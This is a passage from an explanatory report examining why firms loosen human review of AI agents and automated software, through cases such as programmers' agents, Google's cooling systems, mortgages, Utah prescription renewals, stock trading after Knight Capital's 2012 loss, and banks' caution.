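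### Competition, trust or looser rules

The cases of loosening differ in how well they separate the three explanations:

| Case | Competition | Better AI | Relaxed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers who let agents run most commands | Possible | Possible | Unlikely, since few laws applied |
| Google's data-centre cooling | Unlikely, since staff asked for the change | Possible | Unlikely |
| US mortgages, 1995–2002 | Possible | Likely, since newer software accepted more of the same applications | Unlikely |
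| Prescription renewals in Utah | Possible | Possible | Necessary, since the state had to waive its law |
| Large US banks after April 2026 | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Relaxed rules can't be the general explanation, because buyers loosened control where no rule had changed. Better AI clearly contributed to the change in mortgages. But the more direct reason for Google's staff, programmers and mortgage lenders was that reviewing was slow, tedious or expensive. Competition may have made these problems harder to tolerate, but a monopolist would have faced them too.

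Stock trading is the best example of competition ruling out approval. Trading software sends orders within fractions of a second, and a firm that waited for a person to approve each one would lose the best trades to its rivals. In August 2012, a faulty update at the US firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million of its own money and almost collapsed. Even so, trading firms didn't go back to approving each order by hand, and instead rely on automatic limits, which US rules require.

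Yet firms in the same industry seem to be holding back AI agents. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, though this could change quickly. According to ipushpull, no large financial institution lets agents trade with real money unsupervised, and firms give agents the most freedom in paperwork after a trade. The company sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in describing supervision as normal. If ipushpull is right, fierce competition hasn't yet forced trading firms to trust agents as much as they trust older software. This is probably because older software, like protective relays on power lines, follows fixed rules, which are easier to test.

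Firms elsewhere have also stayed cautious under commercial pressure. Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables said their risk teams' caution could delay AI projects, but disagreed about whether the teams were too careful. The Bank attributes the caution partly to a shortage of AI skills and partly to the teams' wish to prove that they were following the rules. Large US banks restricted customers' agents in October 2026 even though some customers wanted to use them. But these examples cover only a year or two, and supervisors were watching the firms involved.

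The Zhejiang lender that put loan officers back in charge is better evidence of voluntary caution because, like Klarna, it had already tried relying on AI. Both companies suffered from poor results themselves, through bad loans or unhappy customers, and could see those results fairly soon, unlike a health insurer that wrongly refuses a claim.
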